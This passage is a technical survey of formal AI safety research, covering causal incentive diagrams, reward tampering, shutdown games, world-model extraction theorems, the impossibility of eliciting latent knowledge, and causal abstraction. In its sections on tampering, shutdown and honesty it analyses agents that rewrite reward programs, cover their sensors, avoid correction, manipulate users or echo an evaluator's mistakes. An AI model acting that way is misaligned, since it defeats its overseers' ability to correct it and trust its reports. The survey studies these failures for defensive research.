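The copying model is invented for the proof, and a real system with the same graph may behave differently. Suppose users click on four posts when shown neutral ones and six when shown polarising ones, whatever their opinions. The arrow from opinions to clicks can stay in the diagram, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. The system still polarises its users, but resetting their opinions would leave the clicks at six, so it has no instrumental control incentive on opinions. We can therefore use a graph to rule out an incentive in a design, but not to prove that the design has one.

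Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. He suggests adapting Meek's result that variables are dependent in almost all models unless they are d-separated. Even if that worked, it wouldn't show how strong the incentive is, which a designer would usually want to know.

The completeness proof for value of information is the most substantial piece of new mathematics here. An open path shows that X and utility can be statistically dependent, but not that observing X can lead to a better decision, so the proof needs a further construction. According to *Agent Incentives*, a 1999 attempt by Nielsen and Jensen used a faulty criterion, which would have missed that the high school matters for predicting grades. Two other groups later proved the corrected result independently, so it was of interest outside AI safety. The test for an instrumental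 control incentive is just a search for a path. An engineer could do that without knowing the theorem, but would have no assurance that nothing more can be learned from the graph.

### Tampering with the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a reward that a program calculates. If the agent can alter the program or its inputs, it may be able to get more reward without doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem with causal influence diagrams (CIDs).

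In their example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks instead. It has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each of which makes the reward per object +1 or −1. The agent can flip these settings by standing on particular squares. If it visits the user's square, the user corrects both settings. An ordinary optimal agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. In the diagram, a path leads from the agent's action through the reward program to its later rewards. Everitt and colleagues conclude only that such an agent "may" have a goal of tampering, because it would have no such goal if the program already gave the maximum reward everywhere.

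One remedy, which they trace to Schmidhuber in 2007, is to have the agent judge predicted future states with its current reward program. Later changes to the program then no longer affect how the agent scores those states, which removes that path. But a longer path remains, because changing the program would change the agent's later actions, and those actions affect states that the agent cares about now. An agent that takes this into account gains by protecting its current program. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

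The agent can remove the longer path by planning as if its current program will control all its future actions, even though this is false. It then has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

These conclusions depend on the absence of certain arrows from the diagram. The reward program must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the program, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The reward for a state must not depend on which program is running at the time. For the agent that anticipates changes, the program must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

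Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that most of these designs were already in the literature. Their contribution is to state exactly which incentive each design removes and under what assumptions. They think these assumptions would be easy to miss without a causal model. The gain is modest but practical, because a designer can check each missing arrow.

The diagrams also show which incentives remain. An agent could treat the intended reward as an unknown fact and learn about it from the user. Under similar assumptions, its only incentive to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues point out that even this incentive could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

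Protecting the reward program doesn't protect its inputs. In a second grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera, so that even a correct reward program gives it undeserved reward. Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Here too, a suitable design removes the agent's incentive to tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. But the reward program must still interpret those beliefs correctly, and the diagram can't establish that it does.

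### Several decisions and several agents

When an agent makes more than one decision, its incentives at one can depend on what it does at the others. In Carey's example, a lock opens when both digits are 9, so the agent gains by controlling the second digit only if it has set the first to 9. The single-decision criteria can still rule incentives out. If we treat every other decision as an ordinary variable and the criterion finds no incentive, then there is none, whatever the agent does at those other decisions.

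It is harder to tell whether an observation matters. Van Merwijk and colleagues found a complete criterion for graphs in which the agent forgets only information that is no longer useful. This condition can fail, for instance when two decisions serve the same goal, neither is made with knowledge of the other, and each carries information the other could use. This could happen in a group of AI systems with a shared objective but no shared memory. If the best existing criterion doesn't rule out an observation in such a graph, either the observation can matter or the criterion is too weak. Carey proves that observations can matter in one class of these graphs, but there is still no complete criterion for all of them.

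A causal game gives several agents their own decision and utility nodes in one causal graph. Researchers usually assume that the agents' policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. Game theorists more often draw a tree of possible moves. Some variables may exist on only some branches of the tree, and the effect of setting such a variable isn't well defined. The causal graph is also more compact than the tree. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, add that diagrams of this kind can be split into smaller games that are easier to solve.

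The single-agent criteria can fail when there are several agents. Suppose a creator writes posts and a recommender then chooses which to promote. A creator who knows the recommender's policy will write whatever it promotes, so the policy influences the posts. If we treat the creator as part of the environment, the single-agent criteria rule out this influence, because no arrow in the graph leads from the recommender's choice back to the writing. Conversely, the equilibrium assumption limits how the other agents can behave, so a criterion designed for games might rule out incentives that the single-agent criteria allow. Carey leaves the full analysis to future work.

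### The shutdown game

In a chapter written with Everitt, Carey uses CIDs to ask when a human can safely rely on being able to switch a system off. In a shutdown game, the system first takes an action that may influence the human. The human then decides whether to request shutdown, the system responds, and the human receives some utility, with zero as the neutral level.

The system is obedient if it and any further systems it has created would certainly shut down whenever an intervention made the human request shutdown. It is cautious if shutting it down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero. The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever their information implies that letting the system continue would be worse for them than stopping it.

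If all three conditions hold, the human's expected utility is at least zero. The proof splits the possible situations into two groups. Where continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant human requests shutdown and the obedient system stops. Where continuing would be at least as good, the human does at least as well as after a shutdown. So on average the human does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down gives an expected utility of at least zero.

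Without caution, the system could make shutdown disastrous, and a vigilant human then wouldn't request it even while the system was making them worse off than neutral.

Carey's example is a chatbot whose user is equally likely to benefit from continuing the conversation or be harmed by it. Continuing is worth +1 or −1 to the user, and stopping is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate the user and follows their request, it continues only when the user benefits, for an expected utility of 1/2. If it manipulates the user into asking for the wrong thing and then obeys, the expected utility is −1/2. If it manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they ask, the expected utility is again 1/2.

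The honest chatbot and the one that manipulates and disobeys therefore do equally well, but they differ in whether the user could change their mind. Carey proves that a system is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it never leaves the human worse off than shutdown would, even when the human's values and requests change in ways that don't themselves undermine vigilance.

The main proof only compares two groups of situations and hardly uses the graph. Causal modelling matters more in the definitions, where obedience depends on what would happen if the human were made to request shutdown, not just on the requests we observe. The conditions are demanding. A human can be vigilant by requesting shutdown every time, but to be more selective they must correctly judge what the system would do if it continued. The guarantee is also only about an average. Carey concedes that a system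 could satisfy all three conditions while curing cancer and manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. He also finds that no existing algorithm gives a system the incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

### Agents that aren't optimal

The shutdown theorem applies to any policy that meets its conditions, optimal or not. The four incentive concepts are defined in terms of optimal policies, which trained systems may not have.

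This matters less than it seems for the instrumental control incentive, because the soundness proof holds for every policy. If the diagram has no path from opinions to utility, changing opinions can't affect utility, even when the system's policy is suboptimal.

Value of information is less robust, because the graph can rule it out for a variable that a limited system would gain by using. The distance estimate was useless to the calorie recommender because an optimal system can get everything it needs from the step count. But a system restricted to linear rules would do better with the estimate if the estimate were a nonlinear function of the step count and the best intake were proportional to the estimate. Similarly, a grade predictor too simple to learn how good each school is could benefit from knowing race, even though an optimal predictor would not.

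A proof about optimal policies is also a weak guarantee when the incentive is one we want. Suppose every optimal policy obeys shutdown requests, a request comes in one episode out of a thousand, and ignoring it reduces the agent's utility by one unit. A policy that never obeys has a regret, or utility lost compared with the best possible policy, of only 0.001 per episode. Training could easily leave such a small shortfall uncorrected.

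Benthall and Lujan extend SCIMs so that a model can include limits on an agent's decisions and memory, as well as the resources it uses to think. These models can represent agents that don't form beliefs in the ideal way but still optimise within their limits. So far, the framework covers only one agent at a time.

A trained system may also pursue something other than the utility in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues analyze only the objective that designers give the agent, not goals that a learned model acquires on its own. Their results therefore don't cover the agent that learned to move right instead of collecting the coin.

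Even with no hidden goal, the result can depend on which part of the system we call the agent. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning. In this method, a system learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the agent is the whole system and its utility is the reward, a path runs from its action through the future state to its utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility depends on the current state and the action. The future state is then no longer on a path to its utility, so the graph no longer admits the incentive, although the same program takes the same actions and may still shape the future to suit its objective.

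## Proofs about recovering what an agent knows

The incentive criteria are useful only to someone who can draw the right causal graph, and in a complicated environment a capable agent may understand the causes better than its designers. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, under certain conditions, the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the graph and its probabilities.

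Their theorem is about an agent that responds to each intervention on its environment with a policy. An intervention can replace a variable's value with a function of that value, such as a constant or the opposite of a yes-or-no answer. It can also hide some of the agent's observations, or apply one of several such changes at random. If the agent has zero regret under all these interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and joint probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The approximate graph may lack the arrows for weak effects.

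### Two treatments and a hidden variable

An example adapted from Levine illustrates the proof idea. An agent chooses between two treatments and gets a utility of 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. Treatment A cures 80% of patients when a hidden variable H is 1 and none when H is 0. Treatment B cures 60% when H is 0 and none when H is 1. An experimenter who doesn't know these rates tells the agent that H will be 1 with probability α, and watches which treatment it chooses as α varies.

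A cures a fraction 0.8α of patients and B cures 0.6(1 − α). These are equal at α = 3/7, so an optimal agent prescribes B below that value and A above it. If the cure rates a and b are unknown, an experimenter who sees the agent switch at 3/7 can infer that 3a/7 = 4b/7, so a/b = 4/3. Rates of 40% and 30% would produce the same switch, so the experimenter learns only the ratio of the rates.

To get the rates themselves, Richens and Everitt mix the intervention of interest with one that fixes every variable, because the experimenter already knows the utility of each decision in a fully fixed state. We can treat "would respond to A" and "would respond to B" as variables of the patient. With probability q, the experimenter sets H to 1 and makes the patient unresponsive to B. Otherwise, the experimenter makes the patient respond to B and not to A. Treatment A then works with probability aq and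 B with probability 1 − q. The agent switches treatments when these are equal, which gives a = (1 − q)/q. The switch is at q = 5/9 if a is 0.8 and at q = 5/7 if a is 0.4.

The same method recovers the arrows in the causal graph. If the experimenter repeats the experiment with H set to 0, A cures no patients, so H must affect whether patients respond to A. The experimenter can then calculate how often H is 1. If A cures 40% of patients when H follows its natural mechanism, H must be 1 half the time, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The general proof works backwards from the utility in this way, using the probabilities already found to calculate the next one.

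An imperfect agent may not switch treatments at exactly 5/9. If it might choose the worse treatment whenever doing so lowers expected utility by at most 0.05, the switch could fall anywhere between 0.528 and 0.583, and the estimate of a could be anything from 0.71 to 0.89. With a tolerance of 0.01 instead, the estimate would be between 0.78 and 0.82.

### What the theorem assumes

The experimenter must know the agent's utility, because the agent would also switch at α = 3/7 if both treatments had a cure rate of 60% but it valued a cure by A a third more than a cure by B. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, one can't infer both a goal and a model from behaviour, because many pairs fit the same behaviour.

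The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which intervention is in force. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that copes without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the information.

A more restrictive assumption is that the decision doesn't change any variable that affects the utility. This is why the example treats a patient's responsiveness as a fixed trait rather than a consequence of the treatment. The assumption suits classifiers but excludes most robots, whose actions change the world they are scored on. Richens and Everitt expected that it mainly simplified the proof. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment.

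The remaining conditions exclude trivial and finely tuned cases. The theorem requires that no single decision be best in every state of the environment, since an agent could otherwise succeed while knowing nothing. It also holds only for "almost all" diagrams. It can fail, for example, if a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average, because the optimal policy then doesn't depend on that variable.

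The hardest condition to meet in practice is probably that the agent must have low regret under changes to every environment variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal a less complete model, but they don't prove it.

The theorem implies a limit on what an agent can learn from its training data. Suppose the data are records of a disease and a symptom. In general, the records fit equally well whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease. If some method could turn these records into an agent that handled every intervention, we could read the direction of causation from the agent's policies, although the data didn't contain it. So no such method exists unless it uses other data or assumptions. Researchers can therefore use known limits on discovering causes to derive limits on robust learning.

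It also improves on Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970. As Richens and Everitt point out, that theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be constant. But people often quote the theorem as proof that any good controller must contain a model of the system it controls.

### Agents that pursue chains of goals

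*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent sees the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences.

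An agent's choice between goals can reveal a probability. Suppose that pushing a lever opens a door 30% of the time. We ask the agent to push it 100 times and to use its first action to commit to one of two targets, at most k openings or more than k. An optimal agent chooses "more than k" when k is below 30 and "at most k" when k is 30 or higher, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the probability. Even an agent that reaches its goals only half as often as the best possible agent would have to switch between 28 and 32, because outside that range it would be choosing a target with too little chance of success.

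If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Here δ is a failure rate, meaning that for every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the error bound is 0.07. For δ = 0.9, the same bound requires goals with about 1,000 sub-goals. The error is of order 1/√n even for agents that usually fail, and it shrinks faster for nearly optimal ones.

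This bound holds at every n above 1, so it doesn't have the finite-regime gap found in Watanabe's formulas. However, it is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 101, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times P, so we may learn almost nothing about a rare disaster from a competent agent's policy.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy of an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action may contain no information about these probabilities. Such an agent can be optimal without having learned them.

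One experiment tested a simplified version of the extraction algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agent learned to handle longer chains. This suggests that good average performance may be enough, although the environment was tiny.

The proof requires an agent that observes everything relevant and responds deterministically. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to partly hidden environments and randomness. The recovered model also contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. It predicts what follows each action, but if two variables change in the same step, it can't in general be used to determine which causes the other.

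### Exact queries and the agent's internals

Both theorems assume exact queries to the policy. In the chained-goal theorem, the policy is deterministic, so a single response is exact. In the causal theorem, the experimenter receives the full policy for each intervention, including any action probabilities. The proof's algorithm then draws random values of q and counts how often the agent picks each decision. This gives the exact switching point only as the number of draws goes to infinity. In the treatment example, 1,000 draws would estimate the cure rate of 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.05.

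For an agent that switches cleanly once, repeatedly halving the interval would be far quicker, locating q to within 0.001 in ten queries. But an agent with some regret may act at random near the switch, and errors in one probability carry over to variables further upstream. Levine lists the finite-sample version as an open problem. If each query returns only one sampled action, how many experiments are needed to determine the graph and its probabilities to a given accuracy, and how does that number depend on the regret?

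Neither theorem shows whether or how the agent represents the model internally. A lookup table could list the best treatment for every value of α and q, and the experimenter could recover the cure rates from it even though no entry is a cure rate. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows the agent's policy contains the model, but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

The extracted model describes the environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm recovers the agent's own model if we assume instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. This version assumes that the agent has a model, so it isn't evidence that one exists.

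### Training an agent to report what it knows

It would be simpler to ask the agent what it knows. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this problem using causal influence diagrams.

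In their set-up, the agent observes some variables, receives a question about one variable and answers with a value. An evaluator scores the answer against its own best guess, which depends only on what the evaluator can observe. An answer is truthful if it is the variable's actual value, and honest if it is the most probable value under the agent's model. For example, a football referee misled by a mistaken linesman can give an answer that is honest but not truthful.

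When a sufficiently capable agent's observations settle the answer to a question, its best guess is the true answer. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that low regret under all the interventions implies an accurate model. An accurate model then gives true best guesses. We might therefore hope to train honesty by rewarding true answers.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that judges whether code is correct. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs and gets every label right. An agent that reports whether the code is correct matches all 1,000 labels, and so does one that predicts what the engineer will say. The two disagree only later, on a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second agent, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, labels that program correct even if its own model implies that it isn't.

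The impossibility proof generalises this example. It compares a utility function that rewards truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes some under another condition, the same policies are optimal for both functions in training, but different policies are optimal under the other condition. An agent that always maximises agreement is therefore optimal throughout training and dishonest when the evaluator is mistaken. If the training strategy could return any agent that is optimal in training, it could return this one.

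The argument depends mainly on the last "if". Friedl and colleagues call such a strategy indifferent between robustly capable agents. The conclusion follows almost immediately from indifference, much as it does for the agent that learned to move right instead of collecting the coin. The diagrams contribute more to the definitions of honesty and latent knowledge than to this proof.

Real training methods may not be indifferent, since they can favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. If a method reliably favoured honest agents, the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Developers might also choose between these solutions by looking inside the network, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. The word "impossibility" in the title therefore overstates the result, which is that an indifferent strategy can't guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't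 give the probability that training will produce a simulator.

The problem is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. If the engineer always approves programs with a certain bug, an agent that reports the bug loses reward, so every optimal agent gives the engineer's answer. Random mistakes that the agent can't predict don't necessarily have this effect. Friedl and colleagues conclude that an agent that gives the engineer's wrong answer is dishonest because, by Richens and Everitt's theorem, it believes the program has the bug. This conclusion requires the agent to have low regret under all the interventions in the theorem, not only those used in training.

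### Why the results don't conflict

Friedl and colleagues use the 2024 theorem as a step in their own work, and note that the theorem takes the agent's utility as given. In their problem, the developers don't know the utility. An evaluation simulator can have an excellent model of both the code and the engineer.

This ambiguity also limits extraction. Suppose the agent calls a difficult program correct. If its goal is to tell the truth, we should infer that it believes the program works, but if its goal is to match the engineer's judgment, we should infer only that it expects the engineer to approve. We could tell the two goals apart by testing the agent on programs with bugs that the engineer would miss, but we would need another way to know the bugs were there.

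## Proofs from category theory about abstraction

The theorems about incentives and world models start from a causal graph whose variables someone has already chosen. A designer can draw a single node for a user's mood, though that node represents many detailed facts. The theory of causal abstraction gives conditions under which a coarse variable can replace detailed ones, and several groups have recently rewritten it in category theory. Much of their work translates existing definitions, but a few theorems are new.

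### From wiring to probabilities

Suppose a petition passes only if two voters both say yes, and a campaign can run an advert for it. Each voter independently says yes with probability 0.8 if the advert runs and 0.5 if it doesn't.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) separates the wiring of such a model from its probabilities. The wiring forms a category whose objects are lists of variables and whose arrows are diagrams of connected boxes. There is one box for each causal mechanism, and two extra kinds of box copy or discard a variable. The advert, for example, has to be copied because both voters see it.

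In a second category, the objects are finite sets and the arrows are tables giving the probability of each output for each input. To compose two tables, we multiply the probabilities along each route from an input to an output and add up the products, which is matrix multiplication.

A causal model is a functor from the first category to the second. It assigns each variable a set of values and each box a table. Because a functor preserves composition, these choices determine the table for every larger diagram. In the diagram from advert to result, the probability of passing is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with the advert and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 without it. To intervene on the votes, we delete the boxes that produce them and set the votes ourselves.

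Statisticians already know this object as a causal Bayesian network. The functor only makes explicit that the graph and the numbers are separate choices.

### A coarsening that works

A pollster might want to replace the two votes with the number of yes votes. The coarse model then needs this table for the effect of the advert:

| | No yes votes | One | Two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advert | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
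| Advert | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

Its other mechanism passes the petition when the count is two.

An abstraction consists of a functor and a family of maps. The functor sends each intervention on the coarse model to the detailed intervention it stands for. For example, if the coarse model replaces two votes with their count, the functor sends "set the count" to "set both votes". The maps turn detailed values into coarse ones, in this case by counting the votes. They form a natural transformation if, for every intervention, intervening and coarsening give the same probabilities in either order.

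A count of one corresponds to two settings of the detailed model, because either voter could be the one who says yes. The petition fails in both, and it also fails in the coarse model. The two models also agree for the other counts, so the square commutes.

Lorenz and Tull check a larger version that goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues, with 99 voters in three groups of 33. The petition needs at least 50 votes. If we set the first group's count to 20 and the other groups supply 18 and 13, the total is 51 and the petition passes. There are about 573 million ways to choose the 20 voters, but the coarse model can ignore which ones are chosen because the result depends only on the total.

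### Total cholesterol

The sum is not always a safe summary. Spirtes and Scheines used total cholesterol as an example in 2004. Blood carries cholesterol in several forms, mainly LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which goes with a lower risk. If we ignore the minor forms and treat both effects as causal, two patients might look like this (the risks are invented):

| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
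| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 70 | 200 | 5% |
| 160 | 40 | 200 | 12% |

Suppose we want a coarse model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease. The detailed mechanism gives a risk of 5% for the first row and 12% for the second. If we take the total first, both rows become 200, and the coarse mechanism must assign them the same risk. It can't match both 5% and 12%, so no choice of coarse mechanism makes the square commute. The effect of "setting the total to 200" is undefined until we specify how much of it is LDL.

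The total can still be useful for prediction. If three quarters of people with a total of 200 have the first profile, their average risk is 6.75%, and an insurer could use that figure. But a drug that gave everyone the second profile would raise the average risk to 12% without changing the total.

In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) derive two general conditions under which we can merge values of a variable. The first is that the merged values have the same effects. Total cholesterol violates this condition. The second is that the variable's causes affect only which group of merged values occurs, not the proportions within each group. They express the second condition by reversing the natural transformation, so that it spreads each coarse value over its detailed values in those proportions.

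Total cholesterol could meet the second condition. Suppose every diet produced the two profiles in a three-to-one ratio among people with a total of 200. Reaching that total by any diet would then mean a risk of 6.75%. The coarse model would be reliable for choosing diets, but it would fail for a drug that changed the ratio.

### Chains of abstractions

An explanation of a large network might go through several levels, such as from neurons to features and from features to goals. If each step is an abstraction, so is the whole chain, because two commuting squares placed side by side form a larger commuting square. Lorenz and Tull state this as a proposition and call its proof "straightforward to verify". One team can therefore explain the features and another the goals, and their results fit together without another check against the neurons.

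Real abstractions have errors, and Rischel and Weichwald studied how bounds on these errors change when abstractions are composed. They used enriched categories, in which the arrows between two objects carry extra structure, such as a distance between arrows. We can define the error of an abstraction as the largest difference, over all interventions and events, between the probabilities obtained along the two sides of the square. For the cholesterol table, the best single risk for a total of 200 is 8.5%, which is wrong by 3.5 percentage points for each profile.

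Now suppose we abstract the coarse model again, with an error of 2 points. Coarsening two distributions can't move them further apart, so the first error is still at most 3.5 points after the second coarsening. By the triangle inequality, the total error is at most 5.5 points. In the worst case, ten steps with errors of 2 points each could add up to an error of 20 points.

This bound is proved for finite systems without taking a limit, so there is no need to show that an infinite-limit result carries over to them. It also needs little category theory. The theorem doesn't give the error of each step, so the main work in applying it is measuring that error over every relevant intervention.

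### New theorems and translated definitions

In 2022, Otsuka and Saigo described abstractions as natural transformations. They required a map from the detailed graph to the coarse one that sends every arrow to an arrow. Englberger and Dhami object that this excludes ordinary cases. If A causes B and B causes C, a modeller may want to omit B and draw an arrow straight from A to C. No such map exists, because once A → B is mapped to A → C, B → C has no arrow to map to. Lorenz and Tull also consider the 2022 definition better suited to equivalent models than to genuine abstraction.

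Englberger and Dhami instead let the modeller merge variables in a graph, or delete a variable that isn't a common cause of others. They prove that these changes produce exactly the coarse graphs whose interventions can be traced back to the detailed graph. Their main theorem is that, for causal Bayesian networks, their definition of abstraction agrees with one written in terms of the probabilities after interventions. We need a theorem like this to show that a translation is correct, but we learn nothing new from it about any particular abstraction.

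Their result about do-calculus adds more. Do-calculus is Judea Pearl's set of three rules for working out the effects of interventions from a causal graph, even when some common causes are unobserved. Anand and colleagues had shown that applying the rules to a graph of merged variables gives conclusions that are valid for the detailed system. Englberger and Dhami extend this to graphs that also omit some variables.

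Lorenz and Tull report that the 2025 definition needed a correction, and that the corrected version covers only a special case of constructive abstraction. An abstraction is constructive if each coarse variable is calculated from a separate group of detailed variables, as with the three groups of voters. If Lorenz and Tull are right, the 2025 framework unifies less than its title suggests, since Englberger and Dhami present their definition as coinciding with constructive abstraction.

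Lorenz and Tull's paper contains both kinds of theorem. One is a restatement, showing that a constructive abstraction is the same thing as a natural transformation between certain functors. Another is about a stronger property they call mechanism-level abstraction, in which each box in the coarse model must correspond to a diagram of detailed boxes, with a commuting square for each coarse box.

In an example adapted from Lorenz and Tull, a dial fixes a boiler's temperature, which fixes the temperatures of two rooms. A coarse model leaves out the boiler and has a separate box from the dial to each room. It gives the right room temperatures under every intervention on the rooms, so it is a constructive abstraction. When we fill in the details, the boiler's mechanism appears in both boxes, but the detailed model has it only once. If the rules for redrawing diagrams allow random mechanisms, two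 copies can't replace one, just as two coin flips can't replace one, so the abstraction fails at the level of mechanisms. If the rules treat every mechanism as deterministic, two copies are equivalent to one, and the abstraction holds at that level too.

Lorenz and Tull prove that a constructive abstraction works at the level of mechanisms exactly when its grouping of variables passes a test on the detailed graph. For models with randomness, the test is that no detailed mechanism is needed inside more than one coarse box. Deterministic systems, which include most neural networks once their inputs are fixed, only have to pass a weaker test, that no variable in one coarse variable's group is needed inside another coarse variable's box.

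This could save a lot of checking. With 20 coarse variables open to intervention, the usual definition has a separate condition for each of their 1,048,576 subsets. At the level of mechanisms, 20 squares and the test on the graph are enough. Someone could prove this without category theory, by working through the graph from causes to effects. But Lorenz and Tull say the categorical view suggested the stronger property to them, so the borrowed theory led to a new question. They don't yet know how many useful abstractions have the property, although the example with 99 voters does.

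### The conjecture of Beckers and Halpern

Beckers and Halpern conjectured in 2019 that, under a few minor technical conditions, every "strong" abstraction is "constructive". Roughly, an abstraction is strong if the coarse model allows every intervention that sets its variables to chosen values, and constructive if it comes from sorting the detailed variables into separate groups. A proof would mean that anyone looking for strong abstractions need only consider such groupings.

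Englberger and Dhami claim to have counterexamples. In one, two concepts correspond to perpendicular directions that don't line up with the two detailed variables. For instance, if two neurons have activations x and y, the concepts might be x + y and x − y. Each concept depends on both neurons, so the neurons can't be sorted into separate groups, one for each concept.

However, they don't check the conjecture's technical conditions. The definition of an intervention also poses a difficulty. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, raising the sum to 6 while keeping the difference the same changes them to 4 and 2, but if they start at 1 and 3, it changes them to 2 and 4. The intervention therefore doesn't set either neuron to a fixed value, and Lorenz and Tull note that Beckers and Halpern allow only interventions that do. Lorenz and Tull, writing after Englberger and Dhami, still call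 the statement a conjecture.

Their own framework allows the wider kind of intervention. They define a class of abstractions that first change coordinates, for example from x and y to x + y and x − y, and then group the new variables. It is an open question whether every strong abstraction in their wider sense belongs to this class.

### Agents as tables of outcomes

In 2020 Scott Garrabrant applied category theory to a question closer to alignment: how to describe an agent without first deciding where its body ends or what it wants. He introduced Cartesian frames, each of which has a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a table giving the outcome for each pairing of option and environment. Mathematicians had studied these structures as Chu spaces since the late 1970s.

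Suppose the environment is rain or sun, and the agent can always take an umbrella, never take it, take it only in rain, or take it only in sun. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because one option guarantees that it does and another guarantees that it doesn't. It can observe whether it is raining, because for any two of its options, it has an option that acts like the first in rain and like the second in sun.

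No agent can both control and observe the same fact if at least one environment is possible. Suppose the agent could observe whether it takes the umbrella. It could then combine two options, following "never take it" if it takes the umbrella and "always take it" if it doesn't. It would then take the umbrella exactly when it didn't, which is impossible.

This proof uses the table but no category theory. The category is useful for comparing agents. An arrow from one frame to another translates the first agent's options into the second's, and the second's environments into the first's, so that the outcomes match. The theory of Chu spaces also provides ways to combine frames, and Garrabrant used one to represent two agents acting as a team. To apply any of this to a trained system, someone would first have to list its options and environments, which nobody knows how to do for a large network.

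Stuart Armstrong's 2021 category of generalised models describes what happens to an agent's concepts when its picture of the world changes. A generalised model has a set of features, a set of possible environments described by those features, and probabilities for the environments. An arrow between two models is a relation that pairs environments in one with environments in the other. In both directions, the probability of any set of environments must be no greater than the total probability of all environments paired with its members. These relations compose because the inequalities can be chained.

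When both models are finite and have complete probabilities, a theorem Strassen proved in 1965 shows that this condition holds exactly when some joint distribution over pairs of environments matches each model's probabilities and gives positive probability only to related pairs. In this case, the definition restates a known idea from probability.

The condition is also weaker than causal abstraction. For example, one model's environments could be combinations of LDL and HDL levels and the other's could be total cholesterol levels, with each combination paired with its total. If the probability of each total is the sum of the probabilities of its combinations, both inequalities hold. Total cholesterol therefore passes Armstrong's test but fails the test for causal abstraction, because Armstrong's test compares probabilities and involves no interventions.

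### Exact squares and learned models

If a trained network calculates a total of 51 votes as 50.9, the square does not commute, even if the network always predicts the right result. Lorenz and Tull acknowledge that approximate abstraction is important for machine learning but leave it to future work. Researchers outside category theory have defined approximate versions, so the limitation applies mainly to the categorical theorems.

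Networks may also represent more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition. Englberger and Dhami give the example of three concepts stored as three directions in a plane. If the directions are equally long and 120 degrees apart, they sum to zero, so raising all three concepts' values by one leaves the activations unchanged. No map can then recover every combination of the three values. Englberger and Dhami accommodate this by relaxing the definition of a functor. They describe training a sparse autoencoder, a tool that looks for such directions, as searching for a natural transformation. This description specifies what kind of object an autoencoder should find, but it doesn't provide a way to train a better one.

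A harder problem is that the theory doesn't determine which abstraction to use. Every causal model is an exact abstraction of itself, which simplifies nothing. Mapping everything in the model to a single value also gives an exact abstraction, but one with no content. Englberger and Dhami point out that a list of a network's inputs and outputs is an abstraction of the network too, though it leaves out everything in between. An engineer who wants to know whether a system is pursuing a dangerous goal needs an abstraction with a variable for that goal, and has to find it by other means.

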